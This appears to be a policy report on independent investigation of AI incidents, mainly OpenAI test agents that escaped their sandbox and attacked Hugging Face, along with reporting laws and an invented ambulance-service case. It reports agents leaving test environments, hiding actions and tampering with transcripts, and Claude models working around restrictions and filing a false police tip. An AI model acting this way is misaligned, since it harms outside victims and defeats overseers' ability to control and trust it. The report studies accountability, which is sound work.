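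The terms fall short of the pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the programme much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations and that OpenAI had invited them voluntarily, but thought the company seemed to be retreating from the stronger commitment. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, likewise describes its own access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

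Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in full. They look like this beside the two earlier arrangements:

| | Hugging Face investigation | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who works on site | Three people for six days | Six people, continuing | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| What they can use | Datasets on request, but not the main model | Employee-like access, including internal tools | A handful of models and selected internal tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
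| What the company can keep out | Any non-public information | Narrow redactions, with no veto | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| What they can say about the limits | Scope, terms and whether important redactions occurred | Whether redactions affected the findings | Which requests OpenAI refused, and how that affected the conclusions |

Under Transluce's terms, which banned publishing results about internal-only models, the August report could have covered only about 5% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The rest ran on a model that OpenAI never released. The ban matters beyond this pilot because the most dangerous behaviour may well appear first in unreleased models.

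Transluce's unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which oversees OpenAI. The committee can also hear disputes about access and redaction. This arrangement resembles Hogue's classified supplement, except that the supplement could reach opposition leaders, who had a reason to expose a discrepancy.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems covertly work against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so.

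Hogue's inquiry had witnesses confirm the summaries of their interviews before it used them, but under Apollo's terms the employer confirms what its employees said. That protects OpenAI from a careless or mistaken remark, but an employee whose account differs from the company's official one can't get it into the report without other evidence. The Manchester Arena Inquiry found such a difference between MI5's corporate account and what its officers said in private.

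Assessors who are already on site could make the next investigation quicker. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. METR's team at OpenAI will look for misbehaviour that the company's own monitors missed. Such assessors would already know the systems and have security clearance and a desk, so they could start within hours, whereas Hogue's staff waited months for clearances and rooms. But on-site assessors would be investigating a company whose work they had recently assessed, and might have to explain why they had missed the problem.

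### Anthropic's account of its own models

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes an investigation by the company itself. It reports that Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the impact to be minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

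A company investigating itself can read every transcript and rerun its models. Anthropic also disclosed behaviour that reflected badly on it, but it decided which records to search, which actions counted as unintended and how serious they were.

In one case, people outside the company could give their own view of an incident. In July, a Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune) and *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (The Business Times) report that the tip was marked as spam. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

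Hugging Face played a similar part in the July incident, on a larger scale. It had its own logs, announced the break-in before OpenAI knew who was behind it, and published a technical account with evidence from its own systems four weeks before OpenAI's report. When an incident stays within the developer's own network, there is no outside victim to do this, so the developer holds the only records and decides whether to tell anyone.

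## Legal powers to obtain evidence after an AI incident

Some laws now take part of that decision away from the developer. A reporting duty requires a company to tell an authority that something went wrong, and an investigative power lets the authority demand the records behind the report. California and New York have passed reporting duties. The European Union has both, but lawyers can argue about whether they cover a model that its developer never released. After the Hugging Face break-in, the American officials who made legally binding demands for documents were state attorneys general, using consumer protection law.

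### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

Under Article 73, providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within ten if someone has died. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone most of the high-risk rules. Article 55, which matters more for companies like OpenAI, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI signed, sets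 a five-day deadline for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model.

The Commission can also demand documents and information from the developer, test the model itself, ask for access to source code and appoint independent experts to do the testing. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act does not let the Commission question employees under oath, which Hogue could do in Canada. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

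Article 78 requires officials to keep trade secrets and source code confidential, ask only for data that is strictly necessary, and delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose. The duty to delete is a sensible protection against leaks, but it could hamper a later inquiry into whether the regulator had missed something. The Act doesn't require the AI Office to publish the incident reports it receives.

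The Act also excludes AI systems that people use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them.

### Does the Act reach a developer's own tests?

The AI Act's reporting duty may not apply to the Hugging Face incident, because Article 2 excludes research, testing and development of a model before its release. OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, and most of them ran on a model that OpenAI has never released. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, an article on the technology news site The Next Web, states without qualification that the duty applies.

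One of three possible answers is that the exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which could describe what happened on Hugging Face's servers. This argument is weak, because the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, and OpenAI didn't plan to test its agents on Hugging Face.

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat everything a developer does with a model after its main training run as part of that model's lifecycle. If the unreleased model came from the same training run as a released one, the AI Office could argue that the duty already applied to it. Outsiders can't tell whether the two models share a training run, because OpenAI redacted much of the detail about how it trained the unreleased one.

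The remaining agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, so the exclusion for unreleased models is hardest to apply to them. Both kinds of agent used the same message board, and a regulator who could ask only about the released model would still need much of the same evidence.

Even if the Act applies, the AI Office would have to show that the break-in met the definition of a serious incident. Nobody died, and it is debatable whether stolen credentials and a compromised database amount to serious harm to property. A developer that wanted to stay silent could dispute each of these points.

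### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers of the most powerful "frontier" models. The San Francisco public broadcaster KQED reported in *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that the law didn't require OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face attack. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury.

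The statute's exclusion for evaluations is narrower than KQED reports. KQED says it covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but it applies to only one reporting trigger, a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring. Even then, it excludes only evaluations designed to elicit such deception. OpenAI had designed its exercises to measure hacking, so the agents' efforts to hide what they were doing might have required a report if they also showed a "materially increased" risk of catastrophe. That condition is vague, and the developer is the first to judge whether its own model has met it.

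The developer must report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Under the reporting section, which CounselStack reproduces, the report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A company could fit all of this on one page. The office must review the report, but the section gives it no power to demand the transcripts.

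The public can't read the reports either, because SB 53 exempts them from California's Public Records Act. The office or the state's attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets or security. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymous, combined account of the incidents each year. Since only a few companies build such models, the office may have to leave out a lot to keep the companies anonymous.

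New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The Act aligns several definitions with California's but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. A new office in the state's financial regulator will receive the reports and can write detailed rules. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the office can accept compliance with a federal reporting rule instead, and the state's attorney general can enforce parts of the Act against large developers.

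### The FRONTIER Act

A bipartisan group in the House of Representatives introduced a federal bill in late July, days after OpenAI's disclosure. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require any frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. It has four triggers:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the model work, or alters or steals them.
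2. A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm.
3. The developer loses control of the model.
4. The model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Under the bill, a theft of weights or a loss of control counts as an incident even if nobody is hurt, unlike under SB 53. The bill doesn't define loss of control, but agents that break out of their test environment and into another company's servers would be a clear case.

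The 72 hours start when the developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has happened. According to The Next Web's summary of OpenAI's own account, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet without permission in late May 2026, but nobody understood the implications. The agents found and used Hugging Face's credentials between 10 and 12 July. If what the team saw in May was enough for a reasonable belief, the bill would have required OpenAI to report it about six weeks before the attack, and the staff's failure to understand its significance might not have been an excuse.

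The report would contain little more than California's, though the Under Secretary could add requirements by regulation. The bill contains no subpoena power, but it would give the Under Secretary a less direct way to get evidence from the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. These developers would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization", and the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment after an incident. The assessors could see unredacted records and systems and speak to staff, and the Under Secretary could ask for their full report and supporting material.

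This is more access than METR had at OpenAI, and the law would guarantee it. But the company would be the assessors' client, and the assessors would be judging whether it manages catastrophic risk adequately, not finding out what caused an incident.

The bill's approach to redaction falls between the NTSB's practice and OpenAI's. The developer would redact each assessment before publishing it, and would have to describe and justify the redactions. If the Under Secretary or an attorney general thought a redaction went too far, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review it and could read the original in private. The bill does not let journalists or victims request a review.

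Assessment reports and their supporting material would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, the federal law on access to government records. The incident reports would have no exemption of their own, although only officials with a specific need to know could read them. A department could still withhold them under the general exemption for confidential business information, and a requester could challenge that decision in court.

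| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does losing control of a model count by itself? | Only if it leads to one of the listed harms | Only if it causes death or injury | Yes |
| Deadline for a report | Without undue delay; five days for serious cyber breaches under the voluntary code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours to the police if lives are at risk |
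| Can the authority demand more? | Yes: documents, tests of the model, source code | Not under the reporting section | Only through licensed assessors, for the largest developers |
| Can the public read the reports? | No duty to publish them | No; combined figures from 2027 | No duty to publish them; combined figures from 2028 |
| Status | Commission's powers in force since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Before a House committee in September 2026 |

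The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing their own incident-reporting duties on AI developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the California and New York laws, and one in Illinois, as targets. The loss might be small, since those laws more often require harm to have occurred before an incident must be reported. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and still use laws that apply to all businesses.

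Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the House Energy and Commerce Committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September and add rules on containing models, Kelley (2026) reported in August in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page still listed the bill as pending before the committee in early September. Committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

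### What officials demanded from OpenAI

On 24 August Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, issued a subpoena for all potentially relevant documents and data about the attack, under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer laws (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). A court can enforce a subpoena, so this was a much stronger demand than a letter. But Marshall has to connect the evidence to consumers in Alabama, and OpenAI can reply that it wasn't selling them anything when it ran an internal test. Attorneys general also tend to publish such evidence only if they sue.

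A subpoena can produce little evidence. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of.

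OpenAI disputes this account. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI developer had identified. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI's answers to the subpoenas were adequate.

If the case continues, Bonta's lawyers can use discovery, the stage before trial in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Discovery would probably give them more than METR saw, including emails about who approved the tests. But a judge can order both sides to keep trade secrets confidential, and a settlement could end the case before any of the evidence came out in court. Bonta is trying to prove that OpenAI broke the law. He wants an order changing its practices,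 the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation, none of which requires him to explain fully why the agents behaved as they did.

Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its evidence, according to The Next Web, and 42 attorneys general opened a broader investigation. The preservation demand may be the more useful step, because a company can lawfully delete many records until it has a legal reason to keep them. Airlines don't need such a demand after a crash, because the NTSB's rules already require them to preserve evidence.

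Congress mostly sent questions. House Democrats led by Greg Casar sent 23, with an August deadline. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who leads a subcommittee on disaster management, sent 16 and asked for records by 1 October, but his letter couldn't compel an answer. The Next Web points out that such letters often produce documents without useful answers, but it thinks this one had better prospects because OpenAI had already published so much. The remaining unknowns it lists are why the tests restarted on 8 July, who authorised that, and whether anyone passed on what the team had seen in May. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover these questions about managers. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged for a researcher who had investigated the incident to brief senators privately on 16 September.

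In Britain, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister on 4 September. The committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) asks what reporting requirements exist for AI incidents, whether they are adequate, and whether voluntary commitments by AI companies are still sufficient. Onwurah asked for a reply by 18 September and said she would publish it. Her letter could obtain the government's view of its own rules but no evidence about the incident. Commons committees can formally summon people and papers, but that power is of little use against a company whose managers and records are in California.

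Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), dated 31 July, called for an immediate congressional investigation. MacKenzie reports in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* that another coalition asked the administration to open an independent investigation with help from outside auditors. Open letters have no legal force, and in early September two lawyers who had followed the case closely still knew of nobody who had examined the incident without OpenAI's consent.

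### The proposal for a federal investigator

Those lawyers were Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation. At an event LawAI (2026) co-hosted in August, Arnold had called for mandatory reporting and the ability to investigate serious incidents. The two then set out a plan in the Guardian, which Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes at length.

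One proposal is for Congress to create a federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board. It could compel documents and testimony, have its own staff examine the AI systems involved, and bring in outside experts such as METR. To protect developers, it could investigate only after a clear trigger and would have to limit the investigation to that incident. The law would protect some confidential information, and one agency would have priority so that companies did not face several investigations at once.

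The plan would fix the main weakness of the July investigation by letting investigators act without an invitation. It would also separate finding the cause from proving a breach of the law, a separation that attorneys general can't easily make.

The limits that Arnold and Llerena offer to developers are more doubtful. An investigator confined to one incident could face the same problem as METR, whose agreed period left out the agents' later attacks on OpenAI's own systems. The law would need to let investigators follow the same agents and the same fault beyond the original incident. It is also difficult to decide what should trigger an investigation. Requiring serious harm might have excluded the Hugging Face attack, while including any loss of control could have produced more than 80 cases from OpenAI alone. The NTSB handles far more cases than that every year, so the number is manageable,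 but the new body would need to be free to examine most cases only briefly.

Criminal law is a larger obstacle. The NTSB loses its priority if investigators suspect a crime, but most plane crashes are not crimes. An AI agent that breaks into another company's servers would normally be committing a crime if it were a person. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told KQED that the same intrusion by a foreign state would probably violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement. If police and prosecutors took priority in every such case, safety investigators would often have to wait, and the AI developer's lawyers would advise its engineers to say very little. Congress would have to decide in advance which investigation takes priority, and whether prosecutors could use what engineers told the safety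 investigators.

Giving one federal agency priority could leave nobody in charge if that agency chose not to act or lost its budget. State attorneys general obtained the figure of more than 80 incidents, if Bonta's complaint is right, while no federal body was known to be investigating. The law could let the states proceed if the agency had not opened a case within a few weeks.

### The school in Minab

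The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the town of Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, published in November, described press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

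Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

These accounts could all be true, even if the software worked exactly as Palantir intended. Outdated intelligence would be a fault in the data, ignored warnings would be a fault of the people who received them, and too much reliance on AI would be a fault in how the military used the system. To establish which of these faults occurred, an investigator would need to see what Maven showed its operators about the school, how old that information was, whether the screen made its age clear, and how long anyone spent checking it. The military presumably holds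 the classified records of the strike, Palantir knows how its software selects and presents information, and Anthropic knows how it trained the model. Amodei's answer suggests that even a supplier's chief executive may not be able to find out what happened.

None of the laws above would help much. The EU's Act excludes military use. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government", and an investigation would have to establish whether this strike was lawful. The bill's definition also concerns conduct without meaningful human oversight, so the assurance that a human made the final decision would count against any duty to report. If the families sued in an American court, the government could invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security.

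Congress could go further by subpoenaing the Pentagon and both companies, or by passing a law to create a commission, as it did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Either step needs a majority that wants an investigation, and neither would settle who decides what the public may read. The Pentagon could refuse to declassify some passages, and a company could object to others that revealed how its product worked. A sentence explaining why an old image of the school appeared to be current might need permission from both.

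## Running an independent investigation of a serious AI incident

An investigator of the Minab strike might need consent from both the Pentagon and a company to publish one sentence. Most serious AI incidents will raise a similar problem, because the evidence belongs to several owners and releasing it could hurt different people. Investigators save time by deciding early who may read each kind of evidence and what the public will eventually see of it. No official rules for this exist. The table below is a proposal that applies the practices of inquiries and accident investigators to AI evidence.

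| Evidence | Whom release could harm | Who should see it | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access (running the model) | The developer, and the public if the tests reveal ways to misuse the model | The inquiry's engineers, on the developer's premises | Full text of the tests and results, with dangerous prompts redacted |
| Weights | The developer, and the public if thieves copy the model | Nobody outside the developer needs a copy; engineers test a sealed one | A summary that identifies the exact version |
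| Training data | The developer, and people whose data it includes | Two or three engineers, who search it on site | A summary of what the searches found |
| Reasoning transcripts | The developer, whose training methods they may reveal | All the inquiry's readers | Redacted excerpts, with any paraphrase marked |
| Security flaws | Anyone still running the faulty software | Engineers, and the software's maker at once | A secret annex until the maker repairs the flaw, then full text |
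| User data | The users, and others who appear in it | A few readers, with names masked | A summary |
| Staff interviews | The employee, who may face retaliation | The chair and the inquiry's lawyers | A summary that the employee has corrected |
| Government use | The public, if an enemy could exploit the details | Staff with security clearance | A short summary, with details in a secret annex |

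Current practice differs most from the table in the first three rows. In the July investigation of OpenAI's agents, Wijk and colleagues could not run the main model or examine its training.

Investigators need this range of evidence because incidents can have several kinds of cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) distinguishes faults in how the developer built the system, conditions at the time (such as a malicious web page), and errors in what the agent noticed, understood or decided. Transcripts can point to all of these, but to confirm a fault in training, investigators need documents and tests that only the developer can supply.

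The third column follows a principle from *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on controlling AI agents. Access should depend on the reader's role and the sensitivity of the material, and a company shouldn't be able to avoid scrutiny just by calling something sensitive.

### An invented incident

Suppose that Carrow, an invented British AI developer, is testing an unreleased model in early 2027. On 2 March some of its agents leave their closed test network through a flaw in widely used software. They break into a regional ambulance service's computers, looking for more processing power. The dispatch system fails for six hours, and two patients die while waiting. On 4 March the ambulance service's technicians trace the intrusion to Carrow. The Ministry of Defence uses an earlier version of the same model.

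Britain suits the example because a minister there could already order an inquiry with power to demand documents and hear evidence in private. Those powers apply to Carrow only if it is British too. The example also assumes three things that Britain doesn't have: an automatic duty on AI developers to preserve evidence, a standing list of investigators with security clearance, and a judge who must rule on release disputes by a fixed date.

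| Dates in 2027 | Step | People | Precedent or proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 March | Preserve records | 2 evidence custodians, 1 security officer | US airlines already have this duty; for AI it is a proposal |
| 12–19 March | Appoint the chair and set the terms | Chair, 4 lawyers | Established in Britain |
| 22 March–30 April | Open secure rooms and test whether the records are complete | 4 engineers, 10 readers | Tried in the July investigation; the standing list is a proposal |
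| 3 May–20 August | Read the records and run the model | The same 14 people | AI reading tried in July; running the model is a proposal |
| 5–16 July | Hold private hearings | Chair, lawyers, a challenger and an assistant | Established, except for the challenger's wider role |
| 19 July–20 August | Check the summary against the originals | 2 checkers | Hogue's commission did this with another body's report |
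| 23 August–27 September | Settle release disputes | Lawyers and an outside judge | Judges do this in Canada; the deadlines are a proposal |
| 14 October | Publish the report | Chair | Established; the statement about omissions was tried in July |

This comes to 26 people, not counting the judge, and about seven and a half months. Wijk and colleagues had three investigators and a much narrower set of questions, and they published four weeks after reaching their agreement with OpenAI. Hogue's commission took more than sixteen months.

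### Preserving the records

On 4 March no inquiry exists, so no chair can demand anything. The duty should therefore be automatic and start when Carrow learns of the intrusion. The ambulance service should tell the regulator and Carrow at the same time, because telling Carrow first would give it time with the records before the regulator knew. *The Law of Stop* recommends simultaneous reporting for similar reasons, whereas under the EU's AI Act a business using a high-risk system tells the provider before it tells the authorities.

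Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that developers notify a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could then examine the model and demand documents. Ortega bases the design on American rules for aviation, nuclear power and dangerous biological research. However, the proposal covers only models in public use, so it would not apply to Carrow's.

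Most existing reporting deadlines are too long for investigators to secure all the evidence. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) reports that the shortest deadline in the EU's rules for high-risk systems is two days, for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Some of the evidence will be gone by then.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks nine kinds of evidence by how fast they disappear. The contents of the chips' working memory, the exact text in the model's context window, and network traffic in transit are lost first. Unless Carrow was already recording these on 2 March, nobody can recover them. Logs, document stores and agents' saved notes last longer but keep changing. Weights and training data are the most stable and often the most useful for finding the cause,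 but the victim of an incident can rarely get access to them, and the ambulance service has little besides its own network logs.

On 5 March the custodians therefore make Carrow take these steps:

1. Copy the logs and agents' notes before anyone repairs or rebuilds a system.
2. Switch off automatic deletion.
3. Keep the model in working order, with its exact version, its settings, the software around it and the tools it could use.
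4. Keep managers' messages, approvals and warnings about the tests.
5. Compute a hash of every file and record everyone who handles it.

Repairs can destroy evidence even when everybody acts in good faith. On 6 July 2026, after its agents had caused an outage, OpenAI replaced the internal server they were communicating through, which erased their earlier messages. The ambulance service will also urgently want to rebuild its dispatch system, so someone has to copy the system's disks first.

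Step 3 matters because OpenAI preserved its main model in a form that nobody could use. Step 4 follows Sidhu and colleagues, who want developers to keep records of safeguards, approvals and how staff pass on warnings, as well as technical logs.

A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents. If anyone later alters the file, the code will no longer match. But the code can't show whether the file was accurate when the hash was computed. OpenAI copied the agents' message archive on 20 July, after agents had gained control of the system that stored it. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had altered the archive in any way that mattered, but they couldn't rule it out. Investigators will need to compare Carrow's records with others that its agents could not reach.

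### Terms, staff and rooms

The minister names a retired judge as chair on 12 March. Carrow, the ambulance service and the two families have a week to comment on the draft terms, and nobody can veto them. The final version asks five questions:

1. What did the agents do, and in what order?
2. How did their training, instructions, test conditions and safeguards contribute?
3. Who at Carrow had seen warning signs, and what did they do?
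4. Did the ambulance service, the software's maker or the government miss a chance to prevent the harm?
5. Could it happen again, with this model or another?

The terms set a deadline for the report but no cutoff date for the evidence. The chair may investigate any other events involving the same agents, model or fault, which would have allowed investigators in July to examine what the agents did inside OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face.

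The police will also be interested in two deaths and a computer intrusion. The police and the inquiry can work from identical copies of the records. The Attorney General can promise that prosecutors won't use what witnesses tell the inquiry against them, as the Attorney General did for the Grenfell Tower inquiry.

Security clearances delayed Hogue for months, so the example relies on a list of about 60 people who already have clearance. Some of them could come from American states' new schemes for approving evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that California passed a law in September 2026 that lets a state agency designate organisations with the right expertise and independence. The law doesn't require developers to use these organisations, so evaluators still depend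 on developers' goodwill, as Kalkar and colleagues say they do across the field.

Many people on the list will therefore have worked with developers. The chair can refuse anyone who worked for Carrow or assessed it in the past two years, and publish any remaining ties among those appointed. This might exclude the people who know Carrow's systems best, but they can give evidence as witnesses. Public money pays for the inquiry, so its staff don't depend on Carrow for their next contract.

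The inquiry has two secure rooms. One is at Carrow, where the engineers run the model on machines with no outside connection because it has already escaped once. The other, in a government building, holds the transcripts and interview notes. Wijk and colleagues wrote part of their first draft on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI sent it to their own accounts the next morning. Nothing suggests that OpenAI misused the draft, but investigators shouldn't have to leave notes about whom they suspect on the computers of the company they are investigating.

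The engineers first check whether Carrow has handed over everything. They pick 200 connections at random from the ambulance service's logs and look for the agent action behind each one. If they can find only 60, Carrow has more to deliver. Investigators used a similar test in July, but OpenAI supplied both sets of records then, whereas Carrow never held the ambulance service's logs.

### Reading more than people can read

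If Carrow's collection is the size of July's, it holds 1,300 transcripts of one million tokens each, or about 750,000 words per transcript. At 250 words a minute, one person would need 65,000 hours to read it.

Ten readers working 30 hours a week for 16 weeks could read about 7% of the collection in their combined 4,800 hours. So AI has to do most of the first reading, and not all of its mistakes in July were minor. Wijk and colleagues thought a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes. Their first search for deception missed the agents' tampering with their own transcripts, and a later search specifically for tampering still missed cases they already knew about.

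The inquiry checks its AI readers in four ways:

1. Two models from different developers search for the same behaviour, and people settle the disagreements. Both models run on the inquiry's own machines, so no competitor sees Carrow's records.
2. Engineers add 100 invented examples of tampering to copies of the transcripts and count how many each model finds.
3. People read a random sample of the passages that both models marked harmless.
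4. People read, in context, every passage that the report will rely on.

The third check shows how much a sample can prove. The collection divides into 130,000 passages of 10,000 tokens, each of which takes half an hour to read. If readers check 300 harmless-looking passages and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such passages contain something the models missed. That takes 150 hours, or perhaps twice as long, because the agents' shorthand makes little sense without context. Since 1% of 130,000 is still 1,300 passages, the inquiry could conclude that Carrow's agents did not commonly hide their actions from staff, but not that they never did.

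The engineers can also run the model. An inquiry into human decisions has no equivalent test. Suppose they repeat Carrow's test 200 times with tasks the agents can complete and 200 times with impossible ones. If the agents try to leave the test network in two of the first group and 30 of the second, the impossible tasks almost certainly contributed. A single rerun would prove very little, because a model can behave differently each time.

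According to The Decoder, METR has proposed using AI to search the training data for similar behaviour and removing parts of the data to see how the behaviour changes. Removing data would mean retraining the model, which would probably take too long for an October report, but the chair could ask Carrow to do it under supervision and publish the result later. On 14 May, the chair publishes a short interim statement of the basic facts and any urgent safety advice.

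### Private hearings with a challenger

The inquiry's lawyers interview Carrow's staff one at a time, then call 14 witnesses over eight days in July. An engineer might testify that she told her manager on 18 February that agents had reached an outside website, while Carrow's written statement dates the first warning to 4 March. Officers' own testimony similarly undermined MI5's corporate account of the Manchester bombing. The engineer is more likely to speak freely if nobody from Carrow is in the room, and a British inquiry chair can already exclude the company's lawyers.

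By July the inquiry's lawyers will have spent four months building their account of events. The challenger is a barrister with security clearance, advised by an AI engineer. She reads everything, questions witnesses after the lawyers have finished and argues against the inquiry's theory where she thinks it is weak. For example, she might ask whether the agents were looking for processing power, or whether one badly worded instruction had sent them to the ambulance service. Dehghantanha and Homayoun likewise advise investigators to keep open the possibility that a system worked as its makers intended and still caused harm.

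The challenger's role is a proposal, because she argues about more than secrecy, unlike Ronald Atkey in the Arar inquiry, and represents nobody, unlike a special advocate. The families can send her questions in advance, but she can't tell them any secret answers. They may reasonably want a lawyer on their side as well, and the chair could appoint a special advocate for them.

The inquiry sends warning letters on 2 August to anyone who faces criticism. If it can't tell the engineer's manager that he was warned on 18 February, because that would identify the engineer, it shouldn't criticise him for ignoring the warning. It may instead find an email that proves the same point and that it can show him.

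### Checking the summary

The readers draft a summary of the secret evidence, and the two checkers, who had no part in writing it, trace each factual sentence to its source. If the summary has 120 such sentences and each takes two hours to trace, the checking takes 240 hours, or about four weeks for two people working 30 hours a week each.

They need to check the sentences against the transcripts themselves, because AI-written notes can contain the same kind of error as the Canadian committee's summaries. After one AI reader played down the malicious change to Hugging Face's code, the investigators asked a second to review the episode. It suggested that the first might have *overstated* the concern, since other agents had approved the change. The two readers made related mistakes, probably because they ran on the same model, and only a person who looked at the original caught them.

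Statements about timing need particular care. OpenAI's transcripts had approximate start and end times but no time for each action. Wijk and colleagues estimated the missing times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In about 139,000 test cases, their estimates were typically off by 12 seconds, but the worst was off by about nine hours. An error that large could reverse a finding about whether a Carrow agent reached the ambulance service before or after somebody received a warning.

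### Settling release disputes

On 23 August the inquiry sends Carrow every draft passage that uses its secrets. The rest of the process has fixed dates:

1. By 6 September Carrow must object passage by passage, explaining who would suffer and how. The inquiry may publish anything to which Carrow hasn't objected.
2. By 13 September the inquiry's lawyers accept each objection, suggest other wording or contest it.
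3. By 27 September a judge from outside the inquiry rules on what remains.

Two weeks is enough time for Carrow. In August 2026 OpenAI returned one draft of a long, highly technical report in about five days, and a later version in about one day.

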